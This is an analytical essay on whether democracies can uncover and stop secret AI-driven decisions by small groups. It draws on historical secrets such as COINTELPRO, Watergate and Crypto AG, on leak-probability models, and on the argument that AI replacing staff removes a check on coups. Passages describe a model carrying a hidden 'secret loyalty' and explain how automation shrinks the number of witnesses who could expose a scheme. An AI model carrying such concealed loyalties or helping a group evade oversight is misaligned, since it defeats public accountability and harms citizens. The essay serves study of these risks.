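# Can democratic institutions detect and constrain hidden, concentrated AI-driven decision-making?

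## The claim and the five conditions it depends on

Governments in most democracies use software to help decide which tax returns to examine, who qualifies for a benefit and which visa applicants to interview. Some of these programs follow rules written by people. Others rely on machine learning, which extracts patterns from past data, and in the last few years officials have also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read and sort documents. Whichever tool is used, the law normally treats the outcome as the act of a minister or an agency, who must answer for it to voters, legislators and judges. Those people can hold the minister or agency to account only if they find out what happened.

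Many people expect that if a small group secretly let AI systems make important decisions, democratic institutions would detect and constrain this. They argue that an employee would talk, someone who had lost out would complain, or a reporter or auditor would notice something odd, and a parliament or court would then stop it. This argument rests on distributed scrutiny, meaning oversight by many independent people with no one in charge.

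The claim has a modest form and a strong one. In the modest form, democracies catch and stop the hidden automated decisions that officials can make with today's tools. In the strong form, they would also catch a small group that governed through far more capable AI, able to do work that now takes thousands of civil servants. Lawsuits, audits and public inquiries provide evidence about the modest form. Nobody has a case of the strong form to study, and past cases are relevant to it only to the extent that whatever exposed them would still exist. For example, a secret that came out because a clerk had to know about it is little evidence of what would happen if AI did the clerk's work.

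### Hidden, concentrated, AI-driven

In a hypothetical case, the transport minister of a mid-sized democracy and two advisers use a language model to rank 4,000 applications from towns for road-repair money. The published criteria are traffic and road condition, but the minister and advisers also privately instruct the model to favour districts that the governing party might lose. The top 500 towns get paid based on the ranking alone.

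A decision is hidden when the people entitled to judge it cannot see that it exists, how it came about or what it is really for, whether because someone conceals this or because the system cannot be inspected. The road scheme is clearly hidden. A points formula for school places that is printed in the official gazette is not hidden. Few parents read it and it may well be unfair, but anyone can work through it. A ministry whose annual report mentions "advanced analytics" in its grant-making is an intermediate case, because a careful reader can tell that software plays some part but not that it chooses who gets the grants.

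A decision is concentrated when the few people who control it need no one else's consent or cooperation. Three people with access to the payment system can make such a decision, but a road budget doesn't qualify if parliament has to vote the money and several hundred engineers have to inspect the roads. It is harder to classify a decision by a minister who needs the signature of a senior civil servant whom she can dismiss the same day. Whether the signature requirement constrains her depends on the consequences of a refusal and on whether anyone would hear of it.

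A decision is AI-driven when an automated system's output determines the outcome in practice, even if a person signs it. The road money is a clear example, since no one intervenes between the ranking and the payment. An official who has a model summarise each application, but then reads the application and decides for herself, is not making AI-driven decisions. The hard case is the official who signs whatever the model recommends. *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* (Sorota, 2025) describes how this can happen. The recommendation becomes the default, then the rule, and the official becomes a clerk who seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages deviation and partly because the clerk has forgotten how. The essay offers a sketch without measurements, but it shows why a signature can't establish who or what made the decision. A rate of agreement can't establish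 this either, because an official who overturns 4 recommendations in 1,000 may be approving the rest without scrutiny, or the model may be right the other 996 times. To tell which, an investigator would want to know how long she spends on a file, whether she has the application in front of her, and whether she catches a wrong recommendation inserted as a test.

### What people cannot see, and why

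A system's existence, workings and purpose are separate secrets, and each takes different evidence to uncover. An invoice or a talkative colleague can reveal that a model exists. Working out how it ranks towns takes access to the model and its data, and someone who can analyse them. Purpose is usually hardest to establish, because if marginal districts happen to have bad roads, a ranking that favours those districts looks much like one that favours bad roads. Investigators then need the instruction itself, or someone who was present when it was given. Sometimes only one of the three is hidden, as when American officials used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants and the recipients could see the cancellation but not the method. If a developer had built a secret loyalty into the road model, a disposition to serve a particular person while appearing to serve its official users, even the minister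 would not know the model's real purpose.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) adapts to governments a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for private disputes. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something and have some ability to estimate what it is. For example, they may know that an agency holds photographs of detainee abuse, but not what the photographs show. A secret is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence, so that outsiders have no reason to ask about it.

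Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The sorts of people who know can matter more than one might expect. In his example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome dramatically, since their main duty is to enforce the law and they may take their objections to other officials. If the public learns of the plot right after the killing, he still counts the secret as deep, because nobody outside could have influenced the plot.

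How deep a secret is also depends on how broadly it is described, which is the problem with a phrase like "advanced analytics". The public knows that the ministry uses software, but it is a deep secret that the software decides which towns get money, taking the next election into account. Pozen makes the same point about wartime weapons research, which everyone expected but hardly anyone could have described in detail.

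His doubt that "secret laws" can be very deep secrets bears directly on the strong form of the claim. He reasons that officials have to disclose a rule at least to those who will enforce it, so more people learn of it. In the road scheme, the model applies the rule, so officials don't have to tell any enforcers, and only three people know it.

A secret can remain dangerous after it becomes shallow. Condon, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. The public may know exactly what information is being withheld and still have no means of obtaining it.

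Opacity is a related idea that concerns understanding more than concealment. A system is opaque to a person who cannot learn how it reaches its output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the system's workings secret on purpose. The person examining the system may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may be a machine-learning model whose internal mathematics does not translate into steps a person can follow, so even an expert with full access cannot explain its output. A disclosure law helps with the first and hiring engineers helps with the second. Neither is enough for the third, so an auditor has to test how the system behaves, for example by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the district.

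Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that opacity is a relation between a person and a system, so the same program can be opaque to an applicant and clear to the bank that runs it. He calls this shallow opacity, where the institution could find out the reasons and give them but chooses not to. When even the experts cannot explain the output, he calls it standard or "black box" opacity. His third kind, deep opacity, concerns data and is unrelated to Pozen's deep secrets. Nobody can know in advance everything that a dataset might reveal once analysts apply a new method to it or join it to another dataset, so nobody can honestly promise that it is anonymous. This threatens privacy, as Müller says, but it presumably also threatens people with something to hide. The minister who publishes her list of 500 winning towns cannot be sure what a statistician will learn from it five years later.

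Müller adds that people who ask about a decision want reasons that justify it, not merely a causal account. Courts want the same. Human officials are often poor at explaining themselves too, and he cites work arguing that critics hold machines to a higher standard. That comparison is fair up to a point, but a judge can put an official under oath and ask who told her to make the decision.

### Patrols and alarms

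Someone has to look, and political scientists have long argued over how legislatures do this. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) answered the complaint that the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies by distinguishing two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of what agencies do without waiting for a complaint. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and raise the alarm, and they step in when someone does. The paper argued that Congress preferred fire-alarm oversight and had not neglected its duty. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides summarise why legislators prefer it. They spend effort only on what their constituents care about, can claim the credit, and leave the cost of monitoring to interest groups.

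Alarms suit some automated decisions well, such as stopping a benefit, because the person affected knows it the same week. But in the road scheme, 3,500 of the 4,000 towns were always going to be turned down, so a rejection letter gives a town no reason for suspicion. People pull an alarm when they can tell that they have been harmed, and a deep secret keeps them from knowing. Others also have to believe the alarm. An opposition mayor would probably allege favouritism in any year, so her complaint is weak evidence even when she is right.

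Patrols don't depend on complaints, but they cost money and check only a small share of what government does. If an audit office picked one in twenty spending programmes at random each year, the road scheme would have an 81% chance of not being audited during a four-year term. The office also can't pick a programme that nobody has told it about.

### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in place, the claim that a democracy would detect and constrain such a group comes down to five conditions:

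1. A trace of the practice reaches someone outside the group.
2. Someone able to make sense of the trace, and willing to take the trouble, reads it.
3. That person can publish the finding.
4. A court, a legislature or some other body can compel the group to hand over the rest of the facts.
5. The group obeys that body's ruling in time for it to matter.

If all five conditions hold, the practice comes to light and stops. If any one fails, the road scheme survives. When the ministry publishes no list of winners and nobody in the office talks, no one starts looking. If the list is public but the local paper that might have compared it with the election results closed years ago, the evidence goes unexamined. A statistician who does make the comparison may face a secrecy law or a libel threat and keep it to herself. If she publishes, she has a suspicious correlation, and the minister can reply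 that marginal districts have terrible roads. The dispute stays there unless someone can demand the instruction that went to the model. And if a court gets the instruction but annuls the awards three years later, the towns have already spent the money on roads.

Detection happens when someone outside the group can show what it is doing. If the purpose is hidden, detection may not happen until the fourth condition is met, because only the compelled document proves the purpose. Constraint happens when the group stops or alters the practice, or when someone repairs the harm. The detection lag is the time from the start of the practice to public proof of it, and the correction lag is the time from that proof to the end of the practice or the repair of the harm. A country can have a short detection lag and still have a long correction lag.

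Not every case requires all five conditions. A minister who fears the next election may drop the scheme the day newspapers report it, without a court getting involved. Fear of exposure may also stop her from starting, which the list omits because it covers only steps taken after a scheme begins. But in both cases the group chooses to give way. The claim is that others could force it to stop, which requires the fourth and fifth conditions to hold in some form, even if a newly elected government does the forcing. The steps also don't always come in this order. For example, a lawsuit about something else can force the release of a document that becomes the first trace.

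The chance that all five conditions hold is lower than the chance that any single condition holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds 80% of the time and that they are independent, so whether one holds doesn't affect the odds of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each holds 90% of the time, it is 59%. For all five to hold 80% of the time, each would have to hold about 96% of the time. Nobody knows the true figures, and they can't be calculated directly from the historical record because it doesn't include the secrets that never came out.

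It is also doubtful that the five conditions are independent. If each holds 80% of the time, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 80%, if the failures always coincide, to zero, if every episode has exactly one failure. Failures probably cluster, because a government that intimidates its staff will often put pressure on newspapers and judges as well. Suppose half of all episodes happen where institutions are healthy and each condition holds 95% of the time, and half happen under a government that has weakened every condition to 65%. Each condition still holds 80% of the time on average, and all five hold in 44% of episodes, compared with 33% if they were independent. But the rate is 77% in the healthy half and 12% in the weakened half, where a group planning to govern in secret is more likely to be found.

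The best optimistic reply is that exposure can come by several routes. A leak, a complaint, a pattern in published data or an auditor's visit could each meet the first condition. If each has only a 35% chance of producing a trace, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 82%. If two of the four are closed, perhaps because AI has replaced the staff who might have leaked and the scheme is missing from the auditor's list, the chance falls to 58%. The routes can also share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on a far more extreme subject, note that institutions which depend on the same models may fail together. Reporters, auditors and judges would face this risk if they all checked documents with the same AI system.

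Extra routes also help mainly with the early conditions. Many people can notice something, and a good number can publish it, but in most countries only a few bodies can compel a government to produce its files, and the outcome may depend on whether a minister obeys a single court's order. Even if exposure were certain, the fourth and fifth conditions, at 80% each, would both hold only 64% of the time.

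## How democracies uncovered secret power before AI

Nobody has yet caught a government ruling through AI in secret, so most of the evidence on the five conditions must come from older secrets. Five such secrets are well documented: an FBI campaign against American political groups, the Watergate cover-up, an Italian Masonic lodge with members in the cabinet, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, and a Swiss cipher firm that belonged to the CIA. They differ a good deal in how many people knew, what exposed the secret, and how much was still going on when the public found out.

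### COINTELPRO and the burglary at Media

In August 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a "counterintelligence program" against the American Communist Party. The Bureau later added programmes against Trotskyists, the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations and the student left. According to *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report for the Senate's Church Committee, the FBI approved 2,370 of the 3,247 actions its agents proposed. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing people of adultery, falsely labelled activists as police informers, and had the tax authorities audit a professor to leave him less time for politics.

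The Bureau told only staff who needed to know, but that still included many people. By March 1968, one of the five programmes ran in 41 field offices. No agent appears to have exposed the programmes while they lasted, and the testimony suggests this was because few agents considered whether they were constitutional. Only one of the Bureau witnesses whom the committee's staff questioned had doubts. Another, asked whether anyone had ever discussed the issue, answered, "No, we never gave it a thought."

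People outside the Bureau had hints as well. A paper prepared for FBI director J. Edgar Hoover's 1958 cabinet briefing described anonymous mailings and informants trained to stir up quarrels. Similar papers for a House subcommittee went further, though nobody now knows how much of them Hoover read aloud. The staff found no record that any of these officials asked for more. Attorney General Ramsey Clark was sent a ten-page memorandum containing one very revealing sentence, but thought he had probably not read the memorandum, or not carefully. Another former attorney general said he could not have stopped the Bureau anyway. A trace had reached people with authority over the FBI, but the second condition failed because none of them pursued it.

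The decisive evidence of the FBI's COINTELPRO programmes came from a burglary. On 8 March 1971 eight activists broke into the Bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole more than 1,000 documents and posted a selection to newspapers. Most of the papers at first refused to print them, but the Washington Post checked that they were genuine and put the story on its front page. Some documents carried the caption "COINTELPRO", a word unknown outside the Bureau. Carl Stern, a reporter at NBC, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what it meant, and the Justice Department released the first documents in autumn 1973. The Bureau had already officially ended the programmes on 27 April 1971, fifty days after the burglary, citing "security reasons".

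Investigators needed two attempts to uncover most of the rest. In 1974 a Justice Department committee under Henry Petersen reviewed the programmes using the Bureau's own summaries, which left out the targets' names. It judged the interference with free speech "insubstantial" and advised against a criminal investigation. Senate staff then reviewed more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents, deposed many of the agents, and reached a far harsher verdict.

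They also found that the closure had not quite ended the practice. The April 1971 order allowed agents to propose similar actions case by case. When the committee asked for a list of these, the Bureau first reported none and later two, and the committee discovered a third on its own. Ruling out others would have required searching more than 500,000 case files.

### Watergate and the tapes

The Watergate investigation moved much faster, partly because the police arrived during the crime. The Levin Center's *The Watergate Investigation* (2025) recounts that seven operatives from President Nixon's re-election committee broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters on 28 May 1972 and again on 17 June. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities (The Watergate Committee)* credits a security guard with alerting the police the second time. The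 police arrested five men carrying surveillance equipment and more than $3,500 in cash.

The Watergate burglary was public within hours, but only the operatives and a circle of campaign and White House officials knew who was behind it. The White House denied any connection, and Nixon won re-election in a landslide that November, as the U.S. Senate notes in its history of the inquiry.

Several institutions then worked on the case more or less separately. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of the Washington Post traced money between the burglars, the campaign and the White House, with help from a secret source whom the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* identifies as the FBI official Mark Felt. John Sirica, the judge at the burglars' trial, doubted that he had heard all the facts and urged the defendants to cooperate with the Senate, which voted 77 to 0 in February 1973 to set up an investigating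 committee. In July, Alexander Butterfield, a former presidential aide, told the committee's staff that Nixon had been recording his conversations.

From then on everyone knew where the proof was, but the White House controlled it. Nixon held out for another year and ordered the firing of the special prosecutor who was demanding the tapes. On 24 July 1974, in *U.S. v. Nixon* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim to an absolute privilege and ordered him to hand over the tapes. According to Teaching American History's *United States v. Nixon*, transcripts came out on 5 August, one of them especially damaging, and three days later Nixon, who had almost no support left in Congress, announced that he would resign. All five conditions held, though the fifth depended on Nixon obeying the Court, which had no means of its own to take the tapes from him.

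### The list in Licio Gelli's office

In March 1981, two Italian magistrates in Milan, Gherardo Colombo and Giuliano Turone, were investigating the banker Michele Sindona and sent finance police to search the premises of Licio Gelli, a businessman who had dealings with him. In Gelli's office near Arezzo, the officers came across a list of 962 members of a Masonic lodge called Propaganda Due, or P2, which Gelli had run since about 1970. The list named ministers, members of parliament, generals and the heads of the secret services, so if it was accurate, the officials best placed to warn the government about the lodge were members of it.

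Nearly a thousand people knew that P2 existed, although Gelli seems to have kept most of them from learning who the others were. The magistrates took the list to the prime minister, Arnaldo Forlani, who hesitated for weeks before publishing it on 21 May. His government fell within days. Parliament set up a commission of inquiry under Tina Anselmi and, in January 1982, passed a law dissolving the lodge and banning similar secret associations.

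The magistrates uncovered the network in an afternoon, but the list identified the members without showing what they had done together. The lodge's purpose was again harder to establish, and three years of hearings did not settle it. Anselmi's commission judged the lodge's influence on Italian politics to be serious, but the courts later acquitted Gelli and others of political conspiracy. Historians still argue over how much P2 decided.

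### A court order for everyone's telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, began collecting the records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk in October 2001. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. President George W. Bush first authorised the programme on his own. From 2006 a secret court approved it under a section of the Patriot Act, and it continued under Barack Obama. Many people knew about the programme, including agency staff, telephone company lawyers, judges and members of the congressional intelligence committees.

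*USA Today* printed the outline of the NSA's phone-records program in 2006, but the government would not confirm it. In 2011 Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two senators on the intelligence committee, warned publicly that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but they could not lawfully say what it was. The secret was already fairly shallow, in Pozen's terms, but outsiders lacked proof.

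People who sued over NSA surveillance before June 2013 had struggled to show that the agency had collected their records. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court. On 5 June 2013, the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could use the order to show that its own records had been collected. In ACLU v. Clapper, a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the following month, and the bulk collection stopped at the end of November.

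### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made cipher machines in Switzerland and sold them to foreign governments. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary delegation that supervises Swiss intelligence, customers did not know that American and West German intelligence jointly owned the firm from 1970, or that some of the machines it exported had deliberately weak encryption that its owners could break. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993 and the Americans carried on.

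As early as 1977, Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police who owned the firm and what the owners did to its machines. The police consulted the army's signals office, which advised obtaining a suspect machine abroad. That took until 1982. A year later the office reported that, even after examining the machine, it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the manual. The office then concentrated on the machines that Switzerland itself used, and the inquiry lapsed.

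Another chance came when Iran jailed one of Crypto's sales engineers, Hans Bühler, for nine months. The firm dismissed him after his return in 1993, the press took up his story, and in 1994 the police questioned him and 20 others. Only two of them could report any manipulation, and the rest had just heard rumours. Crypto's ownership could be traced only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, and in May 1995 the police closed their inquiry without having identified the owners.

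Swiss foreign intelligence had known who owned Crypto since autumn 1993 and was using the weaknesses itself, yet it told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the firm. At any time, only the chief and one or two others in the service knew. No defence minister learned of it until 2019. In 2017, the head of the successor service had refused even to accept a written note on the subject.

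Proof finally came from an internal history of the operation that American intelligence had compiled. The German side obtained a copy around 2005, and that version reached journalists, who published parts of it in February 2020. GPDel then demanded the files, heard 32 current and former federal officials, and completed its report by November, concluding that Swiss law had allowed the cooperation. There was little left to stop, because the company had been split up in 2018. The governments whose messages the machines had exposed kept particularly quiet, and Swissinfo suggests this was because any comment would have amounted to admitting negligence.

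### How long it took

In the table, public proof dates from when outsiders first had documentary evidence of the practice itself, so rumours and unconfirmed reports don't count. The COINTELPRO dates come from the Church Committee's staff and the Crypto AG dates from GPDel.

| Case | Began | Public proof | Detection lag | End or repair | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | Autumn 1973 | 17 years | Official end April 1971; plan to notify victims April 1976 | Ended 2½ years before proof; repair began 2½ years after |
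| Watergate cover-up | June 1972 | August 1974 | 2 years 2 months | Resignation announced August 1974 | 3 days |
| P2 | About 1970 | May 1981 | 11 years | Law dissolving the lodge, January 1982 | 8 months |
| NSA telephone records | October 2001 | June 2013 | 11 years 8 months | Bulk collection stopped November 2015 | 2½ years |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | February 2020 | About 50 years | Company split up in 2018 | Ended 2 years before proof |

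Some of these figures depend on judgement. If the *USA Today* story counts as proof, the NSA's detection lag falls to less than five years and its correction lag rises to more than nine. If the stolen FBI files count, COINTELPRO's detection lag falls to between 14 and 15 years. But on any reasonable choice of dates, every secret except Watergate outlasted a four-year term of office. The road scheme was meant to win an election, and a minister running it could expect to fight at least one before anyone proved it.

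The FBI ended COINTELPRO early because its files had become public and it feared more exposure. No judge or committee had ordered it to stop, which complicates a simple account of courts and legislatures constraining the agency. An optimist can fairly count the closure as a success, but an agency that closes a programme on its own terms can also quietly resume it, and the three later actions suggest that the FBI had kept that option.

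### What gave the secrets away

In all five cases the decisive evidence was a record the participants had made for their own use. FBI agents put their proposals in writing because headquarters wanted to vet them, and approval usually came from an assistant director or above. Nixon taped himself, Gelli kept a membership list, and telephone companies wanted a written order before handing over their customers' records. Sizeable organisations need such records to work. Three people with a language model have much less to coordinate, so they have less reason to write memoranda, although the model's supplier may keep a log of what they typed.

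Insiders also helped expose secret power, but not all of them were rebels. Snowden took documents to publish them. Felt guided reporters while still a senior official, Butterfield told Senate investigators the truth, and Gelli was careless. The engineer who went to the Swiss police in 1977 had first-hand knowledge and chose a proper channel, but the public had no proof for another 43 years. The FBI kept a secret across dozens of offices for fifteen years, even though a secret presumably becomes more likely to leak as more people share it. What the agents believed about their work probably mattered more than their number.

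Rivalry between institutions produced much of the remaining evidence. Petersen's committee, which sat inside the Justice Department and included FBI agents, got summaries, while the Senate got the documents themselves. Similarly, the government in Bern appointed a retired federal judge to investigate Crypto AG but did not give him the intelligence service's old operational files. GPDel demanded those files, withdrew its authorisation for the government's inquiry and hired the judge itself.

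Nearly every account involves luck. A guard at the Watergate was paying attention, and the Milan magistrates were investigating a different man. The Swiss files survived in a converted military installation that the service's director had not heard of until he had been in office for more than a year, and GPDel called their survival a stroke of luck. Defenders of distributed scrutiny may be right that, with enough guards, magistrates and former employees, one of them will eventually be in the right place, but that gives no reason to expect discovery to come early rather than late.

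### The secrets that are not on the list

All five cases are on this list because they were exposed, so they cannot show how often such secrets are exposed, since the total number of secrets could be six or 500.

The lags are biased downward for the same reason, since the slowest cases have not had time to appear. Suppose a government starts two secret programmes every year from 1976 to 2025, and one always comes out after 10 years and the other after 40. At the end of 2025, a historian knows of 40 fast programmes and only 10 slow ones, with an average lag of 16 years. The true average is 25, and half of the 100 programmes are still secret. The same effect can make exposure seem to be speeding up when it isn't, since a programme that began in 2010 can only be on the list today if it came out quickly.

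Crypto AG shows what an undetected case looks like from outside. An insider had made an allegation that was true, but a careful historian counting proven secrets at any time between 1995 and 2020 would have left the case out. Engineers had failed to confirm the allegation, and the police had questioned 21 people and found too little to open criminal proceedings. In 1997 the police sent the company, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive inquiry. These steps were all reasonable, and GPDel found no fault with the police work.

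Archives eventually open, and if there had been hundreds of programmes on the scale of COINTELPRO, historians would presumably keep finding them in old files. This puts some limit on how many big secrets stayed hidden for good, but only where the files exist. When GPDel visited the Swiss federal archive in 2001, the most recent holdings from military intelligence dated from the 1940s, because the service had systematically destroyed its papers. Its successor destroyed more between 2011 and 2014. The American inquiry's published record also has gaps, because the Church Committee deleted three chapters from its final report at the agencies' request, including one on the oversight of their budgets.

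Official investigators can miss operations even when they know the name of the programme they are investigating. After Petersen's committee had finished, a search of the COINTELPRO files in the field offices turned up five more operations that its lawyers had missed, including a set of 37 actions against groups that sought independence for Puerto Rico. It is therefore hard to be confident that investigators would find programmes nobody has heard of.

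Exposure also tended to come after the main damage. In a March 1968 directive, the FBI named Martin Luther King as a leader whose rise it wanted to prevent, and he had been dead for more than five years when the first COINTELPRO documents came out. Voters had already re-elected Nixon when the Watergate cover-up was exposed. The NSA had collected telephone records for more than a decade before the public learned of it, and by 2020 most of the Cold War traffic that Crypto's machines had compromised was of interest only to historians. Detection after 17 years may help the person harmed little more than no detection would.

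### Which reforms lasted

The most serious objection to a pessimistic reading of these cases is that institutions learned from them. If each exposure closes the gap it revealed, the time these secrets took to come out overstates how long a similar secret would last today. The record is mixed. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, which was soon reporting on its own work (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1979) and still exists. The secret court that Congress set up in 1978 to approve surveillance also still exists, as does Italy's ban on secret associations. The American ban on bulk collection has held too, and Congress allowed the Patriot Act section used to justify such collection to lapse in 2020.

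Other reforms were never adopted, were later weakened or expired, or came late. Petersen had recommended that the attorney general forbid programmes like COINTELPRO unless they had prior approval, but William Saxbe, the attorney general who had commissioned the review, issued no such order. His successor, Edward Levi, wrote guidelines for domestic investigations, which later attorneys general loosened. The post-Watergate law providing for independent prosecutors expired in 1999. At GPDel's request, the Swiss parliament made archiving intelligence files a statutory duty, but only after decades in which files were destroyed.

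The collection of telephone records tested the two main American reforms, and both failed at first. The secret court approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew of it but gave the public only hints. More people knew the secret than in Hoover's day, and some of them objected, but the law forbade them to tell anyone who could act on it. The reforms did help in one way that nobody had planned. The document that Snowden leaked, which gave the ACLU standing to sue, was an order from the secret court, which Congress had created after the Church Committee's work. Without that reform, there might have been no such order to leak.

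## Insiders who leak or refuse, and what happens when AI replaces them

To collect Americans' telephone records, the NSA needed help from telephone companies, lawyers, judges and its own analysts, and one contractor, Snowden, went to the press. Most large secret undertakings have this weakness because one person can't read every file or be in 41 field offices at once. Those in charge have to bring in others, and each of them learns something. Any of them might tell an outsider, which would meet the first of the five conditions. They might also refuse to do the work, and if enough of them refuse, the undertaking stops even if the public never hears of it.

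Suppose the minister in the road scheme had no language model. An official who can assess eight applications a day would need 500 working days for all 4,000, so finishing in a month would take about 25 officials. If the minister tells them to favour marginal districts, she has 25 more potential witnesses. If she lets them score honestly and has an adviser alter the list afterwards, some of them will still remember a town with ruined roads that scored well and got nothing, whereas nobody would remember this if a model had done the scoring.

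### The odds that somebody talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on this risk. He wanted to test popular theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. In his model, N people share a secret, and each has the same small probability p of leaking it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. Any leak is enough to expose the secret. The chance that at least one person leaks in a year is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate at which leaks arrive, which makes the chance of exposure within t years

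1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Five weeks later he published a *Correction* (2016) for cases in which the number of people changes over time. The formula above, for a constant number, still stands.

Grimes's formula uses a yearly probability as a rate, which is slightly odd, so even a million conspirators would have at most a 63% chance of exposure in their first year. The effect is small at the sizes that matter here. With 30,000 people over ten years, the formula gives a 68% chance of exposure, while compounding everyone's yearly chance of staying silent gives 71%.

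To estimate p, Grimes took three exposed scandals and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet communications, which Snowden also revealed. With 30,000 people and six years, p comes to 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis, gives 4.20 in a million, based on 6,700 people and 25 years. Unsound forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest of these figures to give conspiracies the best chance of staying secret.

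The table applies his formula to groups of different sizes over ten years.

| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest p | Chance at the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 68% | Over 99.9% |

The 68% is less informative than it looks because Grimes chose p so that 30,000 people would have even odds of exposure after six years. A group of the same size must then have a somewhat higher chance of exposure after ten. He extrapolated the figures for small groups a long way from anything he measured.

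Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that were exposed, so the true leak probability p may well be lower. The cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, and the people they deceived were mainly the men in the study. Hagen also criticises the headcounts. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme.

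Grimes was open about the headcounts and considered them cautious, because counting too many people lowers p, the estimated chance that any one person leaks, and makes secrets look safer. That caution suits an argument that huge conspiracies fail, but it understates the chance that a group of 20 would be exposed. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, p would be 30 times higher, and the group's chance of exposure over ten years would be about 2% instead of 0.08%. Leaving out secrets that never leaked has the opposite effect, and no one knows which error is larger.

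A constant p is also hard to defend, because people weigh what they would lose by talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain much by defecting. Employees at some AI companies stood to lose a lot. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Most people would probably have signed. OpenAI gave way after press reports about his case.

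Whether insiders leak also depends on how strongly they believe in the work. Suppose 1,000 FBI staff knew about COINTELPRO during its fifteen years. By the formula, the chance of a leak would be 6% with the lowest p and 96% with the highest, yet no agent appears to have talked. Leakers also don't act independently. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. And a leak doesn't always expose anything, as happened when the engineer went to the Swiss police about Crypto AG in 1977.

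Hagen, following the philosopher M Dentith, points out that the people who exposed Grimes's three scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst had played no part in the misconduct he revealed at the FBI laboratory. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the health service and went to the press after his managers dismissed his concerns. Hagen adds that these men were still insiders in a looser sense, because they worked where the wrongdoing was happening. The chance of exposure may therefore depend on how many people are close enough to notice, which is harder to count than the number of conspirators or employees. In the road scheme without AI, the 25 assessors would be close enough to notice even if nobody told them anything.

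If the model is right, small groups have little to fear from leaks. If the minister, her two advisers and all 25 assessors knew about the scheme, the chance of a leak within four years would be under 3% even at the highest p. Small groups do get caught, but the model leaves out detection by outsiders, such as the guard who caught Nixon's burglars. The main protection against government by a secret group of three has been how little so few people can do.

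### Replacing the staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection. The report is about seizing a whole state, which is far more extreme than rigging a grant programme, and it says this would require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when it was written. They describe systems that would surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and hacking, and that companies could run in millions of copies. They note that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years.

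Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy, and everyone else to keep the economy going. Because these people can refuse, Forethought regards human reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. This is hard to dispute for coups but less convincing for routine misconduct, since staff who see nothing wrong with an order, like most of the FBI agents in COINTELPRO, won't refuse it.

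Forethought then argues that advanced AI could do these people's work and that institutions would let it. Armies and AI companies would automate to keep up with rivals. Governments might do so to save money and improve services, or because a leader wanted more loyal staff. Even if this forecast of AI's abilities is right, adoption could be slow because it depends on budgets, unions, elections and courts.

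But even partial automation can matter. In the table, cutting the number of people who know from 30,000 to 3,000 reduces the chance of exposure at the lowest p from 68% to 11%. The true fall could be larger, because a leader would presumably keep the 3,000 people she trusts most.

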